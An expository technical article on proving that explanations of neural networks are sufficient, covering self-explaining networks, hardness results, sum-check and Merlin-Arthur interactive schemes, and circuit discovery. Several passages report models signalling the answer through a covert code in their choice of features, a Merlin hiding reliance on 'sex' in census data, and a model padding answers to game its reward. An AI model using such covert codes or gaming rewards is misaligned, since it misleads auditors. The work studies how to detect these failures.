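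The small ball also explains why the subsets can be so small. On MNIST, 1.4% is about 11 pixels, and the rest of the digit stays clearly visible because no pixel changes by more than 0.12. When Bassan and colleagues turned the other pixels black instead, the prediction stayed the same for only 12% of the images, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. So for at least 88% of the images, the 11 pixels are not a sufficient reason in the unrestricted sense, and one run of the network per image proves this. A network trained with the black baseline kept 24% of the pixels and was faithful on 96.5% of images, but its accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

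On CIFAR-10, enlarging the ball made the task much harder. The share of explanations that passed the attack fell from 99% at a radius of 0.01 to 68% at 0.5, even though the explanations at 0.5 kept 32% of the pixels. Accuracy also fell by 14 points at that radius. The task was harder still with random values drawn from the full range. The explanations then kept half the pixels, but only 16% were faithful.

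### Results on text and event logs

For text, Bassan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They also trained it on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced the omitted words with either the mask token or random words. The cells show the share of the text kept and the share of explanations that were faithful.

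| Method | IMDB, mask token | IMDB, random words | SNLI, mask token | SNLI, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1%, 40% | 1%, 89% | 10%, 40% | 10%, 35% |
| SIS | 23%, 98% | 23%, 89% | 13%, 49% | 13%, 45% |
| Trained output | 29%, 98% | 50%, 96% | 39%, 96% | 54%, 95% |

The trained network produced an explanation in about a millisecond, compared with 15 to 95 seconds for the other two methods, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Faithfulness improved a lot on SNLI. On IMDB with the mask token, SIS did equally well with fewer words. With random words, the trained explanations contained about half the text, which is a lot to read.

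A network trained for one kind of masking can also do badly on another. On SNLI, explanations trained with the mask token were 96% faithful under that masking but only 45% when random words replaced the omitted ones. Anyone reporting such a percentage has to state which masking it refers to.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application or an IT support ticket. On four event logs, random sampling confirmed between 41% and 67% of the explanations as sufficient. A weaker size penalty raised this to between 61% and 81%. Anchor, with a limit of ten minutes per case, gave a sufficient explanation for only 2% to 16% of cases. The trained network needed a few milliseconds at most. Its accuracy rose on two logs and fell on the other two, by up to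 four points. An analyst who relied on the network's explanations would still be misled in a fifth to more than half of all cases.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Another problem is that a selector trained together with a predictor can signal the class through its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a single feature is enough for this if there are at least as many features as classes. For example, the selector could keep the top left pixel for every "0" and the pixel next to it for every "1". The predictor would then learn this code and ignore what the pixels contain. According to *Hide&Seek* (2026), two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE, can leak information this way in a wider range of settings, including regression.

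The self-explaining network that kept 24% of the pixels on MNIST evidently did not learn a one-pixel code. A check for baseline sufficiency would not have detected such a code, because keeping that pixel and blanking the rest would preserve the prediction, which is all the definition requires. Random or worst-case filling makes the code harder to use because it hides from the predictor which features the selector kept. Another remedy is to train the selector against an adversary, which the next section covers with the interactive schemes.

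### Propose, then check

The loss function rewards subsets that are sufficient on average over the training data. It guarantees nothing about the subset for a particular input, so the second output is only a proposal, and a separate check has to establish that it is sufficient. The procedure is:

1. Run the network once to get the prediction and the proposed subset S.
2. Check S with a method that suits the kind of sufficiency claimed.
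3. If S passes, report it as sufficient. To make it subset-minimal as well, run the deletion algorithm on S.
4. If S fails, add features and check again, or report that there is no verified explanation.

If the network outputs 11 pixels for an MNIST image, one check can verify that they are sufficient, and at most 11 more reduce them to a minimal subset, whereas deletion from the full image needs 784 checks. If the first check fails, the counterexample helps repair the subset, because any sufficient set containing that subset must include at least one of the features the counterexample changed.

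Each subset the network outputs must still be checked. Checking baseline sufficiency takes one more run of the network, so a deployed system could flag every failure immediately. Checking probabilistic sufficiency on ImageNet would take about two seconds at the speed reported above, using 18,445 samples to estimate the probability to within 0.01. Checking robust sufficiency is still coNP-complete, and the ImageNet network is far larger than those on which verifiers already time out. Training therefore helps least with robust sufficiency, which offers the strongest guarantee.

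Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, tested language models as proposers where checks are exact. A policy of nine rules decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features of the request. One rule blocks an agent from sending login credentials to a public website. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine every subset-minimal reason for a decision. The language model sees the request and the decision but not the rules. It has 30 turns to try altered requests or ask whether a set of features is sufficient.

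Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave a subset-minimal reason in 58% of cases, and in 75% when the prompt also told it to remove unnecessary features. A four-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 examples of the deletion algorithm at work reached 92% on a test set of 64 cases. On three policies it had not seen, however, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were minimal, while Haiku got all 47 cases right. The trained model had learned a routine of about ten checks that suited the original policy, and it made ten checks even on a policy with three features.

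Arunkumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a similar small model, with rewards calculated from the exact answers. Their first reward gave too much weight to sufficiency, and the model began to pad its answers with extra features. A corrected reward stopped the padding but did not clearly improve accuracy on new cases, which went from 53% to 56%. An exact checker can reject bad proposals, but it may not be enough to train a model to make good ones. A policy this small also gives little reason to train such a model, since the deletion algorithm always finds a minimal reason in ten checks.

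In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the effect of removing part of their input. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked whether the answer would change without it, and to what. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself in 83% of cases after training, compared with 9% before. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, was right about Qwen in only 58%. Each prediction is about one specific change, so it can be checked with one run. Li, Guo and colleagues say that more rigorous methods must always validate these self-descriptions in high-stakes settings.

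### Whether training escapes the hardness results

A trained network returns a small subset almost instantly, even though finding a smallest sufficient one is Σ2P-complete. This does not contradict the hardness result, because the subset may not be sufficient or may not be the smallest. An equally fast explainer that was always right, for every network, would have consequences that most theorists consider very unlikely.

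Suppose that for every size n, someone has trained an explainer that takes any ReLU network of that size and any input, and always returns a subset-minimal sufficient reason. The explainer's size is polynomial in n, but training it may have taken any amount of time. We could then use it to solve SAT, with the network from the proof that checking is coNP-hard. If the network built from a formula φ outputs 1 on the input of all zeros, φ is satisfiable. If it outputs 0, the explainer returns the empty set for that input exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

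SAT would then have circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. This is weaker than P = NP, because there might be no fast way to construct the circuits. But a 1980 theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton shows that it would still make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level. The argument runs as follows:

1. A circuit that decides SAT can also find satisfying assignments. Set the first variable to 0 and ask whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. If not, set it to 1. Then do the same for each of the other variables.
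2. Take any question of the form "for every u, is there a v such that (u,v) passes a quick test?" For a given u, finding v is a SAT problem, so some circuit C of polynomial size computes a suitable v from u.
3. The question is therefore equivalent to "is there a circuit C such that, for every u, the pair (u, C(u)) passes the test?" This is a Σ2P question.

Every "for all, exists" question thus becomes an "exists, for all" question, which collapses the hierarchy to Σ2P. The proof itself uses propose-then-check, in which the circuit C proposes each v and the test checks it, so nobody has to trust C.

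The argument applies only to an explainer that returns minimal subsets, is always correct, and handles every network. If the subsets didn't have to be minimal, the explainer could return all the features. The argument does not rule out an explainer that is right for 99.9% of networks, because its errors could fall on exactly those networks that encode hard formulas. It also does not rule out one built for a single trained network, because asymptotic theorems set no limit for a fixed model. The self-explaining networks above explain only themselves, and they also make errors.

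The exception for single networks does not extend to families of networks, even those with only one network of each size. A network could take a formula and an assignment as input and output whether the assignment makes the formula true. The features that spell out the formula are then a sufficient reason exactly when the formula has the same value for every assignment. Checking sufficiency is therefore coNP-hard for a family that contains one such network for each size.

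Other limits would remain even with unlimited computing time. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study explanations that are pieces of a text or molecule and must guarantee the same label for every input that contains them. The complete text "great" is positive, but it also occurs inside "not great", which is negative, so neither "great" nor any part of it can be sufficient. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that an explainer that is always sufficient exists if and only if no input is contained in another with a different label. Inputs with a fixed number of features cannot contain one another, and the BERT experiments avoid the problem by treating each word position as a feature. But nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets that Weinbauer and colleagues examined contain such pairs, so no classifier that fits the labels in those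 nine can have an explainer that is always sufficient.

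## Interactive schemes with a prover and a verifier

An auditor may lack the computing power to check whether a proposed set of features is sufficient. The developer usually has more computing power and knows the model better, but has an interest in the result. Interactive proofs suit this situation. A powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a fast verifier, which accepts the claim only if the answers pass its tests. "Verifier" here means whoever checks the prover's messages, not a tool that searches a network for counterexamples.

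The verifier relies on random questions that the prover cannot predict. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover who claims that two graphs differ in more than their vertex labels. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it picked. A strong enough prover can always tell if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the shuffled copy could have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 24 times in a row is about one in 17 million.

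An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of any true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, coNP, Σ2P and NP^PP, because a computer can check all subsets and completions one at a time, reusing the same memory. Every claim about sufficiency or minimality in the earlier sections therefore has an interactive proof, at least for models with yes/no features.

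| Claim | What the prover has to establish |
|---|---|
| S is not sufficient | one counterexample |
| no feature can be removed from S | one counterexample for each feature in S |
| S is sufficient | no completion gets a different output |
| S is δ-sufficient | at least a share δ of the completions get the same output |
| no set of k features is sufficient | every such set has a counterexample |

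Counterexamples need no interaction, because the verifier can check them by running the model. The claims that S is sufficient or δ-sufficient are claims about a count, so the prover can prove them with the sum-check protocol. The claim about all sets of k features needs Shamir's full construction, which extends sum-check to statements that alternate "for all" and "there is".

### Proving a count

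The sum-check protocol starts by turning the model into a polynomial. For f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), the polynomial g = 1 − x3 + x1x2x3 has the same value as f on all eight inputs. Suppose the prover claims that f outputs 1 on five inputs, so the eight values of g add up to 5. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over x2 and x3 only and sends the result as a function of x1, which is 2 + x1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and they do: 2 + 3 = 5.
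2. The verifier picks a random number for x1, say 10, which turns the claim into "the remaining sum is 12". The prover sends that sum as a function of x2, which is 1 + 10x2. The values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, which add up to 12.
3. The verifier picks 7 for x2, so the remaining sum should be 71. The prover sends 1 + 69x3, and 1 + 70 = 71.
4. The verifier picks 4 for x3, so g(10,7,4) should be 277. It computes 1 − 4 + 280 = 277 for itself and accepts.

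A prover who claimed that the count was 6 would have to send a function whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 2 + 2x1. This function agrees with the true one, 2 + x1, only at x1 = 0. At x1 = 10 the false function gives 22 instead of 12, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Unless a random choice lands on a point where the false and true functions agree, the prover's claim is still false at the last step, where the verifier computes the answer itself.

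In practice, the protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime and picks its random numbers from the possible remainders. Shu and colleagues use the prime 2^61 − 1 and up to 400 variables, so the verifier accepts a false sum with probability below 2^−50.

To prove that S is sufficient for a network, the prover fixes the features in S and shows that the number of completions with a different output is 0. The prime must exceed the number of completions, since otherwise a nonzero count could leave a remainder of 0. Giving each gate of the network's circuit its own variable keeps the polynomials simple. A circuit with a million gates then takes roughly a million rounds, and the verifier does only a little arithmetic in each.

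The prover has to compute a sum over all completions for its first message, and with 700 free pixels there are 2^700 of them. Counting completions is #P-hard for networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in general. The protocol saves the auditor from repeating the search, but the developer still has to find out whether S is sufficient before proving it to anyone else.

SAT solvers can already produce proofs, in formats such as DRAT, that a small separate program checks without interaction. But unless NP = coNP, some true claims of sufficiency have no short proof of this kind, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof always runs in polynomial time.

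### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, borrow the idea of a prover and a verifier but give up exact proofs. They train a classifier that consists of three programs:

- Merlin sees the whole input and selects a few features, such as a small group of pixels, to convince Arthur of the correct class.
- Morgana also sees the whole input, but selects features to convince Arthur of a wrong class.
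- Arthur sees only the selected features, without knowing which program sent them, and answers with a class or with "Don't know!".

Completeness is now the share of inputs for which Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class. "Don't know!" counts as a failure for completeness and a success for soundness, so an Arthur that always gave this answer would have perfect soundness but zero completeness. Both shares are easy to estimate on test data.

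Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from cheating. Suppose that the classes are "boat" and "island", and that sea and sky appear equally often in both. Without Morgana, Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur would learn this code and classify every image correctly from features that carry no information about the class. A self-explaining network can leak the answer through its choice of features in the same way.

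The code stops working when Morgana joins the game. Morgana sends the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island". Training penalises Arthur for such errors, so it learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then no longer use either to get the right answer, and has to send something that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as part of the boat.

In the training algorithm, Merlin receives the correct class along with the input. For an unlabelled input, one could instead search for convincing features for each class in turn. If soundness is high, the search should rarely succeed for a wrong class.

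### The bound on precision

The guarantee concerns the average precision of Merlin's features. Merlin selects a feature from a random input y, and the feature's precision is the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as y. This share is then averaged over y. If the two classes are equally common, the average precision is 0.5 when the features carry no information about the class and 1 when they determine it.

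For real photographs nobody can measure precision directly, because a feature large enough to indicate the class rarely occurs in two images. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore bound it using quantities that are easier to measure. Let ε_c be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur, and ε_s the share on which Morgana succeeds, each taken for whichever class is worse. They prove that

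precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s / B).

B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The other two terms, κ and α, describe ways Morgana could fail to expose uninformative features.

The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, is large if some group of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. The paper's example has 14 images. One class contains six images that each show a different fish, and one image with six fruits. The other contains six images that each show a different one of those fruits, and one image with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur accepts these as evidence. This fails only on the two images with six objects, and Morgana can exploit it only there, so both errors are 1/7. Yet the precision is only 0.5, because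 each fish appears in one image of each class. κ is 6 in this example. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both errors would drop to 1%, and the precision would still be 0.5.

Morgana's relative success rate, α, compares her with Merlin on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use to convince Arthur of a given class. Among these inputs, α is the rate at which Morgana convinces Arthur of the given class when the input belongs to the other class, divided by Merlin's success rate when the input belongs to the given class. A weak Morgana makes soundness look better than it is, and dividing by α corrects for this.

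Computational hardness can also make α small. In another example from the paper, the inputs in one class have exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each input has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can send the k non-zero pixels as evidence for the first class. Morgana has to solve the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, to find them in the counterpart, so she may never manage to exploit these features even though they are uninformative.

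Suppose that Merlin fails on 5% of inputs, Morgana succeeds on 2%, and the classes are the same size, so ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02 and B = 1. The guaranteed precision then depends heavily on κ/α:

| κ/α | Precision is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.65 |
| 39 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

When κ is above about 39, the bound is worse than the 0.5 that uninformative features reach anyway. No one can yet measure κ on real data, so the same two error rates could give an excellent guarantee or none. Wäldchen and colleagues prove only that κ is at most the number of different features an input contains. If features are windows of a fixed shape in a 784-pixel image, that number can be as high as about 784. With κ that high, ε_c = 0.05 and α = 1, a guaranteed precision of 0.9 would require Morgana to succeed on at most one input in about 16,000, and the MNIST test set has only 10,000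 images.

They conjecture that large values of κ do little harm in practice, because Merlin would find it computationally hard to identify the features that exploit them. As evidence they cite *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023), which studies how hard it is to select such misleading features. But the subset sum example shows that computational hardness can also hinder Morgana.

For small tables, an exhaustive search removes the uncertainty about α but not the uncertainty about κ. A record with 14 columns has only 3,432 sets of seven columns, so Morgana can try them all.

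The error rates are also estimates. With 4,913 test records per class, as in the experiment below, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2.1 percentage points that holds for all the rates at once with 95% confidence. Adding this margin to both errors lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.93 to 0.89 for κ/α = 1, and from 0.65 to 0.46 for κ/α = 20.

### Hiding "sex" in census data

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a dishonest developer could hide what a classifier relies on. Using US census records, they trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier to accept only men, in which Merlin could send only one column of each record. They then penalized Merlin during training for sending the "sex" column. For most runs, they removed "relationship" and "marital status", which correlate strongly with sex.

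| Columns | Soundness required? | Penalty | What Merlin sends | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two removed | no | none | "sex" | high |
| two removed | no | 3.5 | "education" for men, "hours per week" for women | high |
| two removed | at least 90% | 3.5 | "sex" | high |
| two removed | at least 90% | 10 | other columns | 45% |
| both kept | at least 90% | 10 | mostly "relationship" | 71% |

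Without a soundness requirement, Merlin hid the discrimination by using its choice of column as a code for the person's sex. Once soundness was required, it could either discriminate openly or hide "sex" and lose the ability to discriminate.

The run that kept all the columns is less reassuring, because Merlin could send "relationship", which is informative about sex, and never had to send "sex" itself. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the features are informative, not that they are harmless. An auditor would at least see the "relationship" column and could ask what it stands for.

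Ordinary explanation methods did much worse on the same task. For each of six common methods, including saliency maps, the researchers trained a network to predict sex while keeping the importance score of the "sex" column low. Every network was more than 98% accurate, and none of the explanations strongly highlighted "sex". Networks that did not receive the column reached only 75%, so the others must have been using it.

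### Testing the bound on digits

MNIST is simple enough for small features to recur, so the researchers could estimate precision directly and compare it with the bound. They used two pairs of digits (2 and 4, 6 and 9). One of Merlin's features for a "4" also occurred in 13 other images, all of them 4s.

The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setup, as it should if κ/α is small. It was close to the precision for larger features but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on identifying one of the two digits. It was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana was an optimiser that could run a new search on each test image.

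A further experiment with five digits compared results with and without Morgana. Without her, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the features were uninformative, so Merlin and Arthur were communicating through a code. Adding her reduced the measured cheating to zero, and errors increased when Merlin could send only a few pixels. These tests support the assumption about κ and α for small images of digits, but they provide little evidence for it in photographs or text, where features rarely recur and nobody can run the same comparison.

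### A guarantee about something else

The bound does not guarantee that Merlin's features are a sufficient reason for any model's output, because precision concerns the true class of the inputs that occur in the data. If every boat in the data is on water and no island is, a patch of water has a precision of 1 for the class "boat".

The guarantee also covers only a classifier trained in this game, not a model that already exists. A developer could use an existing model's decisions as the class labels, though Arthur would still be a separate network from that model. High precision would then mean that Merlin's features are δ-sufficient for the existing model on average, when the free features follow the data distribution.

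The features also need not be minimal. The developer sets how many Merlin may send, and nothing in the game proves that a smaller number would be too few.

Finally, the bound applies to average precision. An average of 0.93 guarantees only that about 65% of inputs get a feature with a precision of at least 0.8. The rest could get features with much lower precision, and the bound does not identify those inputs.

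The game's rules also matter. In AI safety via debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018), a judge hears both sides on every case. Wäldchen and colleagues show that such a judge can always be right while receiving uninformative features. Suppose one class contains the pairs (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8), and the other contains (3,2), (5,4), (7,6) and (9,8). Every number except 1 and 9 occurs once in each class. Merlin always sends the smaller number of the pair, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that contains every number it has received. For (3,4), Merlin sends 3. If Morgana sends 4, Arthur knows the pair. If she also sends 3, Arthur correctly chooses (3,4) over (3,2). Their own game avoids this problem by making Arthur judge each feature separately, so Merlin's feature cannot correct an error caused by Morgana's.

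### Concepts and language models

Pixels are hard for people to read and for the three programs to optimise over, so *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with concepts in the game. A pretrained network first converts an image into scores for a list of concepts. Merlin and Morgana each select a few of these scores, and Arthur classifies the image from the selection alone. Because Arthur can be a nonlinear network, it can use combinations of concepts that the linear classifiers common in concept-based models miss.

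Turan and colleagues report that this system beat both standard concept-based models and the pixel version of the game on complex image datasets. It also reduced reliance on shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. They extend the precision bound to any number of classes by comparing each class against all the others. They acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they use the theory as motivation rather than measuring the bound in their experiments.

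The concepts also introduce a gap in the verification, because the game does not test the network that produces their scores. If the score for "wheel" actually responds to roads, Arthur will still rely on that score, but its label will be misleading.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model, Merlin supplies helpful context and Morgana supplies misleading context. Arthur is trained without information about where its context came from. This is meant to make the model treat a document as evidence that may or may not support an answer.

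In *Bounding Hallucinations*, an article about the same work, Parcalabescu explains why accuracy alone is not enough. If a system gets nine out of ten answers right and nothing marks the wrong one, someone has to check all ten. Evidence that the model used the document would narrow the search for errors, though a model can faithfully use a wrong document.

### Models that prove their own answers

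Merlin-Arthur classifiers offer a guarantee that holds on average over the data. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues aim for one that holds for each answer. Their "Self-Proving models" generate an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct. Shu and colleagues note that the soundness guarantee holds in the worst case, so a badly trained model may fail to prove a correct answer but can almost never convince the verifier of a wrong one.

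For example, a model that gives 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 can add that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53. The verifier does not need to know how the model found the answer or how often the model is right.

To give an explanation, such a model would output a set of features and a proof that they are sufficient. The proof would cover only the statement that the verifier checks. For example, a proof that the answer is 53 does not show which computation inside the model produced it.

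### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

To check a count with the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at the end, which requires the network's weights, and developers often keep those secret. Zero-knowledge proofs let a prover show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer can then prove statements about the committed model, such as "this model gave this output for this input".

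*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for LIME explanations of neural networks and random forests. A bank could prove to a rejected applicant that it ran the agreed version of LIME on the committed model and reported the true result. The prover's task is feasible because LIME needs only a limited number of model runs. It does not search through all completions, so it avoids the exponential computation involved in proving sufficiency.

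The proof prevents a bank from inventing an explanation or applying LIME to a different model, but it does not make LIME's explanations correct. Earlier work, which Wäldchen and colleagues discuss, fooled LIME with models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME samples. A cryptographic proof for such a model would be valid even though the explanation would be misleading.

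A developer could use the same tools to prove a stronger claim, that it ran the sampling test for δ-sufficiency on the committed model and reported the true result. The completions must come from randomness that the developer does not control, because otherwise it could try many samples and report the most favorable result. Proving a computation in zero knowledge also takes far more computation than running it, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

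### How well current models act as provers

If proofs about models are to become routine, AI systems will probably have to find many of them. Shu and colleagues measure this ability with MERLIN-BENCH, a set of 100 tasks in which an AI agent has ten minutes to convince a verifier program. In 36 tasks the agent sends a single certificate, such as a good enough solution to an optimisation problem. Another 40 are interactive proofs, including sum-check and the game with two graphs. The remaining 24 use the existing proof checkers Lean, Dafny and DRAT. The agent gets one attempt at each task and may write and run code.

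The table gives the number of tasks solved by six of the ten models tested.

| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive proofs (40) | Proof checkers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

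Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the best provers can do now. In every interactive task, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 2^−23, or about one in eight million, however capable the prover is.

Many failures had little to do with mathematics. On the interactive tasks, 45% of GPT-5.6-Terra's runs contained practical errors, such as sending malformed messages or losing track of the protocol, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score from 9 to 14. General hints about the right method did not change the score, because Terra more often found a workable approach but failed to carry it out.

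The largest gain came from telling Terra how each problem was constructed and outlining a strategy, which raised its score to 22. Every task in the benchmark has some hidden structure that makes an honest proof feasible in ten minutes. In some sum-check tasks, for example, the variables form a long, narrow grid, so a program can add up the values column by column instead of going through at least 2^288 assignments. A trained network might not have such structure, and if it does, the prover has to find it without a hint.

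## Sufficient circuits inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such structure inside trained networks. They try to identify which internal components produce a behaviour, rather than which input features force a decision. For example, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced most of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words.

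Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. To test one, they let the components in the circuit C compute as usual and give all the others replacement values α, a step known as patching. C is sufficient for the input x if

f_C(x; α) = f(x),

where f_C(x; α) is the output of the patched network. The replacements can be zeros, each component's average over a dataset, or its values on some other input. As with the free features of a sufficient reason, the choice affects which circuits pass.

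Researchers usually test circuits on sampled inputs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each preserved the behaviour, was confined to a small part of the model, and had no unnecessary components. Circuits built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria "to varying degrees".

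### How hard circuits are to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) classifies these search problems for multilayer networks. A local circuit has to reproduce the network's output on one input, while a global circuit has to do so on every input.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Does this circuit reproduce the output? | one run | coNP-complete |
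| Is there a sufficient circuit within a given size limit? | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-hard | #P-hard |

The local search is hard because finding a clique is a special case of it. Take a graph with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. We build a network with one neuron per vertex and one per edge. The input switches on every vertex neuron, and an edge neuron is active only if both of its vertex neurons are. The output is 1 if at least three edge neurons are active. The six neurons for the vertices and edges of the triangle 1–2–3 form a sufficient circuit. If we replace the edge 2–3 with 2–4, the graph has no triangle. Any three edges then touch all four vertices, so the smallest circuit has seven hidden neurons. In general, if the output requires at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons, a sufficient circuit with k(k + 1)/2 hidden neurons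 exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

This network has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and connection weights of 1. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard under all these restrictions. Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty either. The circuit's size depends only on k, so if FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent in the running time must grow with circuit size.

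Checking even one candidate for a global circuit is hard, for much the same reason that it is hard to check a sufficient reason. If a network computes a logic formula, a circuit that always outputs 0 agrees with the network on every input if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no family of polynomial-time algorithms can get within every chosen percentage of the smallest circuit's size. This theorem alone doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that is always within a factor of two, but they also rule out some other kinds of approximation. They describe counting global circuits as #P-complete in one place and #P-hard in another. "#P-hard" is the weaker and safer description, because #P covers counting things that can be checked quickly, and global circuits can't be.

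A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. Such a circuit is easy to search for. We put the components in any order and remove them from the front. The full set is sufficient and the empty set presumably isn't, so at some point removing one more component must break the circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 checks for a million components. Each check is a single run for a local circuit, but still a coNP problem for a global one.

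### Four grades of minimality

Quasi-minimality is a very weak guarantee, since the circuit may contain any number of useless components besides the essential one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define three stronger grades and illustrate them with a small network. It has two yes/no inputs and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
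- v6 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also computes x2 on every input when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks the circuit | all six components |
| locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
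| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

Hadad and colleagues give {v1, ..., v5} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of its five components changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal.

For sufficient reasons, the two middle grades coincide, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Circuits can lack this monotonicity. In the example, {v1} is faithful, adding v2 breaks it, and adding v3 as well repairs it. The deletion algorithm can therefore remove v6 but cannot reduce the circuit below {v1, ..., v5}, whatever order it uses, although one component is enough. In other networks, a single pass may not give even a locally minimal circuit, because a component that was essential when checked can become removable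 later. Repeating the pass until nothing changes fixes this, but with n components it can take about n² checks.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found similar behaviour in the criteria that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small. Removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. A circuit can also satisfy all the criteria, including minimality, while containing a smaller circuit that satisfies them too.

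Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit when there is no size limit.

### Verifying two stacked copies

A circuit that matches the network on sampled inputs may differ from it on inputs very close to them. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to rule this out. A verifier normally examines one network, so they join the original network to a copy in which only the circuit is active, and both receive the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in a given region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it succeeds, the circuit is "input-robust" in that region.

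A second test varies the replacement values. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while all components outside it take the values they have when the full network runs on another input z. The verifier checks every z in a region, so the proof covers infinitely many sets of replacement values instead of a single choice such as zeros. A circuit that passes is called "patching-robust".

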